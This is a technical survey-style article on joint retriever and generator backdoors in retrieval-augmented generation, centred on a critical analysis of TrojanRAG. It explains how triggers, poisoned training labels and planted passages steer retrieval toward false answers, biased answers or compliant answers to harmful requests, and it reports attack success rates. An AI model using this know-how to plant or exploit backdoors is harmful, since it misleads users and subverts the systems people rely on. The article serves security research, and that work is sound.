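# Joint retriever and generator backdoors in retrieval-augmented generation

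## What is a joint backdoor in a retrieval-augmented system?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to a question in a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to 2020, when the AI research group at Facebook (now Meta) introduced it. RAG was meant to help because language models lack information about events after their training and tend to fill gaps with plausible inventions. Adding a document to the collection gives the model new information at almost no cost, without the expense of retraining a large model.

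A retrieval-augmented system has a retriever, which searches a collection of text called the corpus, and a generator, which is a language model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. A joint backdoor affects both retrieval and generation. When a query contains the trigger, the retriever returns passages an attacker has planted in the corpus, and those passages, or a tampered generator, lead to the output the attacker wants. Without the trigger, the system answers as usual.

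### One question, from query to answer

Suppose a shop runs its help page on such a system, and a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of boots. Before she asked, the shop's software had already cut its documents into passages. Mu and colleagues note that long passages blur their main point, while very short ones lose their meaning. The retriever, an embedding model, then turned each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers). Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.

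Her question now goes through the same kind of conversion, and the retriever compares the resulting vector with the vector of every passage. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the step like this:

$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $\mathcal{D}$ is the corpus of $N$ passages, and $E$ is the embedding model. The function $\sigma$ scores how similar two vectors are, and $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores. The score is usually a dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, or a cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The two are equal when both vectors have length one.

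Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to see the arithmetic. Let the boots question have the vector (0.8, 0.6), and let the corpus hold four passages:

- the returns policy, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96
- the rules on exchanges, at (1, 0), score 0.80
- delivery times, at (0, 1), score 0.60
- a history of the shop, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0

With $k$ set to 2, the generator receives only the returns policy and the exchange rules. Some systems add a reranker, another model that scores the first hits more carefully before the final $k$ are chosen. A planted passage must then score high enough with the reranker as well.

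The software then assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the two passages and the question, and the generator writes the reply. In the notation of Tran and colleagues:

$$y = F(q, R(q,\mathcal{D}), P)$$

$F$ is the generator, $P$ is the instruction prompt and $y$ is the answer. Nothing in this formula identifies who wrote a passage, so a stranger's text that reaches the top-k enters the prompt in the same way as the shop's own policy.

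### How a retriever learns what counts as close

The scores depend on training, and the usual method is contrastive training. The retriever sees many queries, each paired with a passage that answers it and a set of passages that do not. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

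$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+))}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)) + \sum_{d^-}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d^-))}$$

The matching passage is $d^+$, the others are the $d^-$, and sim is the cosine similarity. The fraction is the matching passage's share of the total, so it lies between 0 and 1. The loss is near 0 when this share is near 1 and grows as the share shrinks. Each training step adjusts the retriever's weights so that the query's vector moves towards the matching passage and away from the rest. Clop and Teglia draw some of the wrong passages at random and choose others that lie close to the query, which forces the retriever to learn finer distinctions.

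In the shop example, with the returns policy as the match, the share is 0.34 and the loss is 1.08, which looks poor for a passage that already ranks first. Many versions of the loss, including the one in *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), therefore divide every similarity by a small number called the temperature. This magnifies the gaps between scores, so at a temperature of 0.1 the same scores give a share of 0.81 and a loss of 0.21.

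The loss rewards closeness to whichever passage the training data marks as the match $d^+$, even if that passage is a bad answer. An attacker can therefore train a backdoor into the retriever with the same formula an honest developer uses, by changing which passages are marked as matches. Suppose the attacker marks the history of the shop as the match for every query that contains a certain word. If the word barely moves the query's vector at first, the share (without temperature) is 0.13 and the loss is 2.04. This loss is large, so training changes the weights until queries with the word land beside the attacker's chosen passage.

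An attacker also has to keep the retriever useful for everyone else, so the training mixes in ordinary pairs. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which deals with retrievers that an AI agent consults over several rounds of search, writes the total as a clean loss plus a weighted attack loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a$$

The weight $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the attack. Increasing it should associate the trigger more strongly with the attacker's passages, but also raise the risk of worse performance on ordinary queries.

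An attacker can bring the embeddings of a triggered query and a planted passage close together in two ways. The first is to train the retriever so that the trigger moves the query's embedding toward the passage's. Clop and Teglia do this by training only the query encoder and freezing the passage encoder, which keeps the passage embeddings fixed. The second is to leave the retriever unchanged and write a passage whose embedding is already close to those of triggered queries, as Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) do in *Phantom*.

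### Backdoors and ordinary poisoning

Plain corpus poisoning is not a backdoor, because the false or malicious text the attacker adds is active all the time. If someone slips a passage into the shop's corpus that says the shop accepts no returns, every customer who asks about returns may get the wrong answer, and so may an employee who tests the help page. PoisonedRAG, a frequently cited 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, is of this type. It targets questions chosen in advance and plants several passages for each.

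A backdoor must produce the target output when the trigger is in the query and the normal answer when it isn't. Cheng and colleagues train for both with a single objective that has a term for each. If the system also misbehaves without the trigger, somebody will notice the fault. Using a trigger also lets the attack cover more questions. Chaudhari and colleagues describe their attack as working regardless of the rest of the query, so one passage can serve for any question that contains a given name, whereas PoisonedRAG must be prepared separately for each question.

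The boundary between backdoors and corpus poisoning is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Clop and Teglia use whole topics, Alzheimer's disease and nutrition, as triggers, and compare a trained retriever with planted passages that simply discuss the topic. They classify the planted passages as corpus poisoning. A passage about Alzheimer's disease will be retrieved mostly for questions about the disease, whether or not anyone has tampered with a model. Phantom changes no weights either, but Tran and colleagues classify it as a "test-time" backdoor because its passage stays out of the results until the trigger appears. Chaudhari and colleagues also argue for calling it a backdoor, because the effect imitates that of a poisoned training set even though no training takes place.

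"Backdoor" is best understood as a name for a pattern of behaviour, regardless of how the attacker produced it. On this reading, a system has a backdoor if the trigger changes the outcome while clean performance (how well the system works on queries without the trigger) holds up. The topical passage remains a borderline case, since the retriever returns it for the same reason it would return a legitimate one.

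A trigger can be an odd string of letters that no user would type by accident, or it can be a common phrase, the name of a person or company, a topic, or even a grammatical mistake. The choice of trigger determines who sets off the attack. With a common phrase or a topic, it is an unsuspecting user. Clop and Teglia base their whole study on this case, arguing that an attacker gains little from provoking an output that only the attacker will read. Their argument holds for misinformation and advertising, but not for theft. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who types the trigger to get the victim's private documents, which the system returns in disguised form.

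Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual terms in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, calling the word in the query the "target" and reserving "trigger" for an identifier inside the planted code. Below, "trigger" has its usual meaning, the word in the query.

### Four places to tamper

The generation formula above contains everything an attacker could alter. Besides the query, these are the retriever $R$, the corpus $\mathcal{D}$, the prompt $P$ and the generator $F$.

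Attackers gain access to the retriever's weights through the supply chain. Developers download embedding models from public hubs such as Hugging Face, and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a tampered model there and presents it as an improvement. Their system, VenomRACG, targets programming assistants that retrieve sample code. In Clop and Teglia's scenario, the victim installs the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on a dataset the attacker supplied, so the attacker never handles the model. In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) tamper with the query encoder even earlier, during pre-training. Their system, BiasRAG, ties mentions of a social group to a biased framing.

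The corpus is the most exposed part, because many systems fill it from sources that strangers can write to without access to the victim's system. Chaudhari and colleagues mention public websites, Wikipedia and unsolicited email that ends up on a user's disk. Li and colleagues point to code that assistants gather from GitHub and Stack Overflow.

Prompts also have a supply chain, though a smaller one. *PR-Attack* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2025) assumes that people get prompts from a malicious provider through an online marketplace, and the attack hides its trigger in those prompts. Anyone who publishes a language model or sells fine-tuning as a service can tamper with the generator's weights. The attacker in RAGLeak has this kind of access but knows nothing about the victim's retriever or corpus.

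| Design | Retriever weights | Corpus | Prompt | Generator weights | Step that the trigger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanRAG, Cheng and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | retrieval |
| Backdoored Retrievers, Clop and Teglia | yes | yes | no | no | retrieval |
| BiasRAG, Bagwe and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | retrieval |
| VenomRACG, Li and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | retrieval |
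| Phantom, Chaudhari and colleagues | no | yes | no | no | retrieval |
| PR-Attack, Jiao and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no | generation |
| RAGLeak, Chen and colleagues | no | no | no | yes | generation |

No row has a "yes" under both sets of weights, so none of these seven designs has two tampered models that respond to the same trigger, which is what a reader would probably picture from the phrase "joint retriever and generator backdoor". The last column shows that the trigger acts at only one step in each design. The other step relies on the normal behavior of an untampered component, either a frozen generator that accepts claims or follows instructions in its input, or a retriever that returns relevant text.

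All four designs that alter the retriever also alter the corpus, because a retriever can only return passages that are in the corpus. *Backdoor in the Loop* includes a partial exception, an untargeted attack that trains the retriever to promote low-relevance passages already in the corpus, which pushes useful evidence out of the results. This can ruin an answer but gives the attacker little control over what the answer becomes. To produce a chosen output, someone has to write a passage or tamper with the generator.

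An attack that needs two alterations is harder to carry out. Clop and Teglia raise this objection to an earlier retriever backdoor by Long and colleagues, which works only if the victim adopts the attacker's model and the attacker can also edit the victim's corpus afterwards. BiasRAG has the same limitation because the attacker must plant documents after deployment. Clop and Teglia's own design and TrojanRAG avoid this difficulty by having the victim accept both parts from the same source. TrojanRAG supplies a retriever with its corpus, while Clop and Teglia's design supplies a fine-tuning dataset with a corpus. The attacker then doesn't need to edit the corpus later, but the attack assumes that an organisation would take a ready-made corpus from a stranger.

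### What "joint" means

The word has at least three uses in these papers, and they are not interchangeable.

In TrojanRAG, "joint" refers to the triggers. Cheng and colleagues train one retriever to respond to several triggers, each tied to its own planted passages, in a way that keeps the triggers from interfering with one another. In their discussion of limitations, they describe the method as a joint backdoor with different triggers. The generator stays frozen, though someone who reads only the title and the phrase "joint backdoor attack" in the abstract could easily think otherwise.

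Elsewhere, "joint" refers to one text that has to succeed at both retrieval and generation. *Joint-GCG* (2025) searches for the wording of a planted passage using signals from the retriever and the generator at the same time. A change that makes the passage easier to retrieve may make it less effective on the generator, so the search has to weigh the two. *Joint-GCG* reports that a weight that adapts during the search worked better than the fixed weights it tried. Phantom also produces a single passage for both steps, but it creates the part meant for the retriever first and then the part meant for the generator.

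Jiao and colleagues use "joint" to mean altering the prompt and the corpus together, while the weights of both models stay fixed. They set this up as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem determines which passages score highest for the chosen question. The outer problem is to make the generator, given those passages, produce the false answer when the trigger is in the prompt and the correct answer when it is not. Because the trigger is in the prompt and retrieval uses only the question, the planted passage reaches the generator with or without the trigger. The answer therefore depends on how the generator uses that passage.

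These differences matter for any claim that joint attacks are stronger. Jiao and colleagues argue that attacking a single component is less effective because its influence is limited. That may be true of prompts and corpora, but it would not follow that training several triggers together helps, or that a tampered generator adds anything to a tampered retriever. Each of these two claims needs its own comparison.

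### Two rates and their product

To succeed, any attack that relies on a planted passage must meet two conditions, which Mu and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The retriever must rank the passage among its top-k results, and the passage must then lead the generator to produce the attacker's output.

Each condition has a rate. The retrieval rate is the share of triggered queries for which a planted passage reaches the top-k. The compliance rate is the share of those retrievals after which the generator gives the target output. The attack success rate is the share of all triggered queries that end in the target output. When success can come only through a planted passage,

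$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{retrieval rate} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

If the planted passage reaches the top-k for 80 of 100 triggered queries, and the generator complies in 70% of those 80 cases, the attack succeeds on 56 queries (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). The overall success rate can never exceed the smaller of the two rates. An attacker who perfected only the passage's effect on the generator would succeed on 80 queries. Perfecting only retrieval would bring the total to 70, provided that the generator complied at the same rate in the 20 new cases.

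Clop and Teglia report retrieval and final success separately, so their results show bottlenecks in both retrieval and compliance. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents, their backdoored retriever returned the planted passage for every Alzheimer's query. With Vicuna as the generator, the attack succeeded 75% of the time when the system passed on three passages, 35% with five and 17% with ten. The whole loss therefore comes from compliance, which fell as the prompt included more harmless passages. By contrast, for nutrition queries with an untampered retriever and Llama-3 as the generator, a planted passage reached the top ten for 37% of queries, and the attack succeeded for 37%. Llama-3 complied practically every time it received a planted passage, so only better retrieval could have helped the attacker.

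The two rates are linked, though. A larger $k$ gives a planted passage more chances to be included but also surrounds it with more competing passages. Clop and Teglia found that generators followed an inserted instruction less often the lower it ranked in the list. A retriever backdoor that moves a passage from eighth place to first may therefore raise compliance without changing the generator.

Multiplying a retrieval rate from one experiment by a compliance rate from another can misstate how often an attack succeeds in the complete system. When Clop and Teglia tested generators on their own, by inserting instructions among nine retrieved passages, the average success rate against Vicuna never rose above 27%. In the complete system, with ten passages from the HotpotQA collection, the Alzheimer's attack on the same generator succeeded 62% of the time, more than twice that rate. They suggest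 that the instructions in the complete system fitted the topic of the query better.

The condition attached to the identity also deserves attention. Sometimes the target output appears without any help from a planted passage, because the generator makes the same mistake by itself. If this happens in a share $b$ of the cases where retrieval failed, the formula becomes

$$\text{attack success rate} = r c + (1-r)\,b$$

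with $r$ for the retrieval rate and $c$ for the compliance rate. In the example above, a $b$ of 5% adds one success from the 20 missed queries, for a total of 57. That is harmless when the target output is a particular web link, which no generator would invent. It is a real problem when the target is one of two possible labels, or insecure code. Li and colleagues report that their planted code reached the top five in 51.29% of cases and that the generators produced vulnerable code in more than 40% of targeted cases. Dividing one by the other suggests a compliance rate of about 78%, but only if the two figures cover the same queries and the generators write no vulnerable code unprompted, which is a generous assumption about code generators.

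The product also does not measure concealment. A retriever that returned the planted passage for every query would have a retrieval rate of 100% but would be useless as a backdoor. Evaluations need to measure clean performance separately and, for attacks on retrieval, how often the retriever returns the planted passage when the trigger is absent. In PR-Attack that frequency is high by design, so the relevant measure is compliance without the trigger, which should be close to zero. The identity does not apply to RAGLeak, because its attacker plants no passage and the retriever returns the correct passages.

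## How does TrojanRAG tie several triggers to several answers?

TrojanRAG appears to be the first design that trains several triggers into one retriever and gives each its own false answer. Cheng and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published it in 2024.

The Shanghai group was responding to the drawbacks of putting a backdoor in the language model itself. Outsiders can reach many commercial models only through an API, so they can't alter the weights. An attacker who does have the weights must pay for expensive training and may damage the model's performance on unrelated tasks, and the provider's next update may remove the backdoor. A retriever is much smaller, and the group trained theirs on four Nvidia 3090 graphics cards, which are sold mainly for gaming.

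In TrojanRAG's threat model, the attacker uploads the retriever and its corpus to a public platform as a ready-made way to bring a language model up to date. The victim connects the package to a model of her choice, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of access to the retriever often unrealistic, so the 13 attacks they compare in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* don't include any that modify it.

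Cheng and colleagues consider three scenarios. An attacker can type the trigger himself to generate rumours to spread, or to skew statistics that someone compiles with the model, such as a tally of film reviews. An ordinary user can set off the backdoor by accident and become its victim. The planted passages can also get a model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

### Building the package

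The attacker first chooses two kinds of trigger. Rare tokens are short, meaningless strings of letters, which Cheng and colleagues insert into a query three times. Ordinary phrases are ones a user might naturally use to begin a question, and one insertion is enough. The group expects the rare tokens to keep working if the victim keeps training the retriever on clean data, but they did not test this.

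To create the passages, the attacker picks a small random sample of questions from a dataset, chooses a false answer for each, and asks a second language model, the teacher (GPT-4 by default), to write passages that support it. If a passage fails to support the false answer, the attacker asks again, and two or three rounds are usually enough. For the question-answering and classification tests, every sampled question gets five passages. If the question is where the next Olympic Games will take place and the false answer is China, each passage gives a different account of how China became the host. The passages have to stay on the subject of the question because the victim's model is frozen and has not been trained to follow irrelevant text. The attacker therefore prepares them separately for each question, as in PoisonedRAG.

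The attacker then adds short summaries in the form of subject, relation and object, such as "next Olympics, host, China", which Cheng and colleagues call a knowledge graph. During training, the attacker uses these summaries as correct matches alongside the planted passages, which gives the retriever a compact version of the link it has to learn. When the researchers removed the summaries in an ablation test, retrieval got worse for both triggered and clean queries. They don't explain why the summaries help with clean queries.

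### One loss for every trigger

In the last step the attacker trains the retriever on clean and triggered queries together. With $\theta$ for the retriever's weights and $m$ for the number of triggers, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{c}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_{i}(\theta)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is the contrastive loss on clean queries and their proper passages. Each $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the same loss on queries that carry trigger $i$. For these queries, the matches are the planted passages and their summaries, and the non-matches are passages drawn at random from the corpus.

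Cheng and colleagues start with an objective for the complete system, including the generator. It counts how often the system answers clean queries correctly and triggered queries with the target output. A count changes in whole steps, so it has no gradient for training to follow, and an attacker with only API access to the victim's language model couldn't obtain gradients from it anyway. They therefore train only the retriever, using an objective that leaves out the generator, and assume the generator will base its answers on the retrieved text.

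The terms in the sum aren't weighted to favour the attack, so their balance depends on the number of examples. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, TrojanRAG used 1,200 poisoned queries and 58,293 clean ones, so only 2% were poisoned. Such a small share can still be enough to plant the backdoors, probably because all the queries with a given trigger share that feature. Their updates push the model's weights in a similar direction, and updates from clean queries about thousands of different subjects mostly don't oppose it.

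TrojanRAG assigns each trigger to one type of question, "who", "where" or "when", and all triggered questions of the same type share one false answer. Every triggered "who" question leads to "Jordan", every "where" question to "China" and every "when" question to "2024". The retriever therefore has three associations to learn, although each question still has its own five passages to make the shared answer sound relevant. Cheng and colleagues avoid giving each of the 1,200 queries its own false answer because the retriever would then have to match many queries to many answers, and could easily return a confusing mixture of passages. A generator that receives such a mixture may decline to answer.

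The simplification makes the attack much less subtle. One of the group's examples is a question about who sings a particular song in the sequel to *The Lion King*, and the poisoned answer is "Jordan". A user who asked two such questions in a row would probably notice that something was wrong. The design is better suited to proving that the attacker controls the output than to making people believe a specific lie.

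### Ninety per cent on Natural Questions

The main experiments use four question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, WebQuestions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA) and two classification datasets. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage. In the classification tasks, the generator labels film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) or sorts news items into four topics (AG News). The default retriever is DPR, a widely used model from 2020, and Cheng and colleagues also test two newer ones, BGE-Large and UAE-Large. The generators are Vicuna, LLaMA-2, ChatGLM and Gemma, each with about seven billion parameters, and a smaller test covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The generator receives the top five retrieved passages. The Natural Questions corpus holds 5,186,735 clean passages and 6,000 planted ones, or about one planted passage in 865.

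The group compares TrojanRAG with a clean system and with a prompt-only attack, which puts poisoned examples in the prompt and leaves retrieval unchanged. Their main measure is the exact-match rate, which, despite its name, counts any output that contains the expected answer. A reply that mentions "Jordan" only to reject it would therefore count as a success for the attacker. Exact match is still a better guide than their second measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping text, because even the clean system with Vicuna scores 45.73% on the second measure for the target output.

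The table below gives exact-match percentages on Natural Questions. The first four numeric columns show the share of triggered queries that produced the target output, and the last three show the share of clean queries answered correctly.

| Generator | Target: clean system | Target: prompt-only attack | Target: rare tokens | Target: ordinary phrases | Correct: clean system | Correct: rare tokens | Correct: ordinary phrases |
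|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.0 | 14.5 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 41.99 | 39.29 | 43.78 |
| LLaMA-2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 40.77 | 36.75 | 41.49 |
| ChatGLM | 57.0 | 11.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 43.53 | 40.38 | 45.66 |
| Gemma | 2.5 | 38.5 | 76.5 | 86.0 | 50.50 | 49.35 | 44.34 |

With Vicuna, the target output appears for about 90% of triggered queries, up from 5%, and the type of trigger makes little difference. All the scores for the target output are multiples of 0.5 percentage points, which suggests a test set of 200 questions. If so, the gap between 90.0 and 89.0 is two questions and could easily be due to chance.

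These results also imply that Vicuna complies at least 90% of the time, unless it produces the target more readily without planted passages than with them. In Clop and Teglia's experiment with five passages, the same generator complied only 35% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of planted passages. Clop and Teglia's planted passage had to compete with harmless text, whereas TrojanRAG plants five passages per question and retrieves five, so a well-trained retriever can give the generator only false passages that agree with one another. The requests also differ, and a model may accept a false fact more readily than an instruction to insert a link.

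ChatGLM's clean system, with no planted passages and no backdoor, produced the target output for 57% of triggered queries. Cheng and colleagues don't explain this result. Since the other three generators score 5% or less on the same task, the cause probably lies in how ChatGLM phrases its answers or in how the group scored them. The attack raised ChatGLM's rate by 26.5 points to 83.5%, so reporting the final figure without the baseline would overstate the attack's effect. Gemma's baseline is also high on the film reviews, a two-way choice in which its clean system gave the target label 44.66% of the time.

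The prompt-only attack also worked much better on Gemma than on the other models, so TrojanRAG improved on it less there. The paper reports an average improvement of more than 80% in exact match over the prompt-only attack. However, the published figures for rare tokens give an average improvement of about 62 points across the four generators and six datasets, and only about 23 points for Gemma alone. On AG News with Gemma, the prompt-only attack reached 75.4% and TrojanRAG reached 85.75%.

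HotpotQA was harder to attack. With Vicuna, the clean system gave the target output for 4.29% of triggered queries, and the prompt-only attack raised this to 15.23%. TrojanRAG reached 75.00% with rare tokens and 60.93% with ordinary phrases. On WebQuestions, phrases did better than rare tokens, at 90.00% compared with 74.76%, so neither kind of trigger is reliably stronger. However, the WebQuestions scores for phrases appear to come from only 30 questions.

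TrojanRAG mostly preserved accuracy on clean queries. On Natural Questions, the rare-token retriever lowered every generator's accuracy by one to four points. The version with ordinary phrases slightly raised accuracy for three generators and lowered Gemma's by six points. The prompt-only attack did far more damage, cutting Vicuna's accuracy on clean queries from 41.99% to 17.36%. But on film reviews, the rare-token retriever lowered ChatGLM's accuracy from 97.14% to 85.86%, a clear exception to the claim that TrojanRAG matches a clean system. A routine evaluation would detect that drop.

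### Retrieval depth, reasoning and larger models

Planting five passages per question and retrieving five favours the attacker. Cheng and colleagues measure retrieval with precision, the share of retrieved passages that are planted, and recall, the share of a question's planted passages that the retriever finds. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Suppose the retriever ranks all five planted passages first. If it retrieves one passage, precision is 1 and recall is 0.2, so F1 is 0.33. If it retrieves five, precision and recall are both 1, so F1 is 1. If it retrieves ten, precision drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, because five of the ten are unrelated passages.

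In the TrojanRAG experiments, F1 peaked when $k$, the number of retrieved passages, was close to the number of planted passages. The generator's responses followed the same pattern, improving at first as $k$ grew and then getting worse. An attacker who publishes the package can recommend a value of $k$, but the victim can choose another. Retrieving more passages weakened the backdoor, but the researchers warn that clean performance is then hard to maintain.

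Asking the generator to reason step by step before it answers didn't help the victim. A model that reasons carefully from five passages that agree will usually reach the answer they share. TrojanRAG tested step-by-step prompts on Natural Questions with Vicuna and LLaMA-2, for both kinds of trigger, with and without worked examples. The exact-match rate for the target output rose in six of the eight cases. With rare-token triggers and no worked examples, Vicuna's rate rose from 90.0% to 96.5%. The largest fall was LLaMA-2's, from 88.5% to 83.0% with ordinary phrases as triggers.

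Better retrievers and generators didn't weaken the attack either. The two newer retrievers improved normal answers but also strengthened the backdoor, perhaps because a model that learns normal associations well also learns planted ones well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled normal queries better than the small models and still gave the target output at high rates. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't transfer to current generators, which may be better at detecting when a passage contradicts facts learned in training.

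### Bias and harmful requests

Two further experiments look more alarming than the factual ones, partly because of their design. In the first, Cheng and colleagues used BBQ, a set of questions built to reveal social bias. A typical item names two people and asks which one did something discreditable. The researchers assigned a fixed, offensive answer to each category of question (age, gender, nationality, race and religion) and used ordinary phrases as triggers, so that unsuspecting users would receive these answers. Averaged over Vicuna and LLaMA-2, the systems gave the chosen answer to 94% of triggered queries and still answered 92% of clean queries correctly.

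In the bias test, half of the queries (29,250 of 58,500) were poisoned and half of the passages were planted. On Natural Questions, 2% of the queries were poisoned and about 0.1% of the passages were planted. A high success rate is much less surprising when the retriever is trained on as many triggered examples as clean ones. The bias test shows that one retriever can hold several offensive associations at once, but an attacker could hardly hide that much planted text from anyone who looked at a sample of the corpus.

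The second experiment used AdvBench, a collection of requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. The attack again poisoned half of the queries, and planted passages made up 71% of the corpus (2,475,000, against 990,000 clean ones). These passages contained compliant answers to the harmful requests. Across five generators, 15% to 61% of queries with rare-token triggers produced an exact match with the planted content, as did 9% to 69% of those with ordinary phrases as triggers. GPT-4 rated 29% to 92% of the outputs harmful for rare tokens and 24% to 90% for phrases. Without a trigger, the models refused more than 96% of the requests.

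The wide ranges reflect differences in safety training. Vicuna and Gemma produced harmful answers readily, while LLaMA-2 and ChatGLM did so less often. The successful attacks also show less than they first appear to, because the harmful text was already in the corpus and the generator mostly had to repeat it. Someone who wrote that text learns nothing new from the output. The risk is greater for a company whose public assistant starts giving such answers under the company's name.

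### Do the triggers interfere with one another?

Cheng and colleagues claim that the backdoors are orthogonal, so they don't interfere with each other. Orthogonal directions are perpendicular, which makes their dot product zero. Suppose the "who" trigger shifted a query's vector by (1, 0), and the planted "where" passages lay in the direction (0, 1). The shift would add 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 to the query's dot product with those passages, so the "who" trigger would not help retrieve them. The paper offers a proof and pictures as support, but neither establishes the claim.

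The proof considers training on one task at a time, where the tasks are clean retrieval and each of the backdoors. Each update is perpendicular to the gradients of all the other tasks, so a small step that improves one task leaves the rest unchanged. If every loss is also convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl, the authors conclude that training settles at a point that suits all the tasks. But a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, and the published algorithm has no step that makes the updates perpendicular. It trains on the sum of the losses, and the authors mention orthogonal gradients in their limitations as an idea for future research.

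The proof also relies on statistical independence. Cheng and colleagues assume that queries for different backdoors have zero covariance, meaning that they don't tend to vary together. The gradients for two backdoors can still overlap, because covariance is calculated after subtracting the averages. Suppose examples of one backdoor move the weights in the direction (1, 0.5) on average, and examples of another move them in the direction (0.5, 1). Even if the individual examples were independent, the dot product of the two average directions would be 1, so a training step for the first backdoor would also affect the second.

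A smaller flaw in the proof concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The proof requires the sum of the rates to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite. In the paper's schedule, the rate rises to a peak $\ell$ and then falls linearly, reaching zero after $N$ steps, so the rates sum to about $\ell N/2$ and their squares to about $\ell^2 N/3$. Both sums are finite for any finite $N$ and grow without limit as $N$ does, so the schedule never meets both conditions at once. Neural networks train well without meeting these conditions, but the proof depends on them.

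TrojanRAG plots the queries using principal component analysis, which reduces vectors with hundreds of entries to a few entries by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. In the plots, triggered queries form clusters separate from each other and from the clean queries. The axes of such a plot are perpendicular regardless of the data. Separate clusters show that the retriever can distinguish the triggers, which is a weaker property than orthogonality, and the plots would not show any overlap in the discarded directions.

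Research on image classifiers suggests that ordinary training on a summed loss can accommodate several backdoors, so TrojanRAG's triggers may not interfere even though the proof is flawed. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, trained classifiers on an objective of the same form, a clean loss plus one loss for each trigger. They put ten triggers into one model, each on 1% of the training images. The triggers succeeded 98.5% of the time on average when they all led to the same label, and 88.0% when the target label depended on the image's original class. With a tenth as many poisoned images, the averages fell to 82.9% and 38.4%. One model can therefore learn several triggers without any special geometry, though different targets become hard to maintain when poisoned examples are scarce. A retriever is a different kind of model, so these figures are only a rough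 guide.

In the same study, when the researchers injected triggers one after another, later ones often overwrote earlier ones. The first trigger's success rate fell from 91.85% to 2.48% after two more were injected. Some triggers also activated each other's backdoors, in one case 93.66% of the time. The overwriting gives some reason to doubt that TrojanRAG's rare tokens would still work after further training by the victim, although the later training in the image study added new backdoors rather than using clean data.

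A transfer test in the TrojanRAG paper provides the most direct evidence against orthogonality. Cheng and colleagues swapped the triggers and found that one trigger could activate a shortcut trained for another, with competitive success rates. Even triggers outside the training set worked. If the triggers were orthogonal in the sense of the example above, a trigger trained for "who" questions should not activate a shortcut trained for "where" questions. Cheng and colleagues present this transfer as a strength, because an attacker could switch to new and less conspicuous triggers after releasing the retriever.

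A simpler explanation fits both the clusters and the transfer. The trigger may move a query towards the planted passages in general, while the rest of the question determines which of them rank highest. Each planted passage is about one particular question, so a "where" question already resembles its own five passages more than passages about a singer. If this is right, TrojanRAG ties its answers to types of question, and the different triggers are largely interchangeable. Training a retriever with a single trigger for all three types, and checking whether it performs worse, would show whether this is right, but Cheng and colleagues report no such run. If phrases outside the training set can activate the backdoor, innocent users may also activate it more often than the attacker intended.

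### What the clean baseline leaves out

The clean system in these experiments has neither TrojanRAG's planted passages nor its backdoored retriever, and Cheng and colleagues cite both absences to explain why it so rarely produces the target output. The rise from 5% to 90% with Vicuna therefore reflects the combined effect of the passages and the retriever, and it doesn't show how much the retriever's training contributed.

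The planted passages could account for a large part of the rise. A capable language model wrote each one to fit a specific question, so even an unaltered retriever would tend to rank it highly. PoisonedRAG relies on this and does not alter the retriever. TrojanRAG's training may still raise the retrieval rate, but measuring by how much would require a run with the planted corpus and an unaltered retriever. TrojanRAG compares its attack with a clean system and a prompt-only attack because its authors say they know of no earlier attack that uses RAG to put a backdoor into a language model. However, its references include the retriever backdoor by Long and colleagues, which appeared a few months earlier.

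Zhang and colleagues found in their benchmark that adding a trigger often changed the answers of systems that nobody had attacked. This is unlikely to matter much for a target such as "Jordan", which a model would seldom produce by chance. It matters more for the classification tasks, where any change that pushes a review towards "positive" counts as a successful attack.

If the retriever would return the planted on-topic passages even without a backdoor, the backdoor's main function may be to keep them from being retrieved when the trigger is absent. The accuracy figures for clean queries test this only in part, because most questions in the dataset have no planted passages that could mislead the generator. A stricter test would use only the questions that have five false passages each in the corpus and ask them without their triggers, but the paper gives no separate result for those questions.

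## How can a backdoored retriever deliver instructions, bias or unsafe code?

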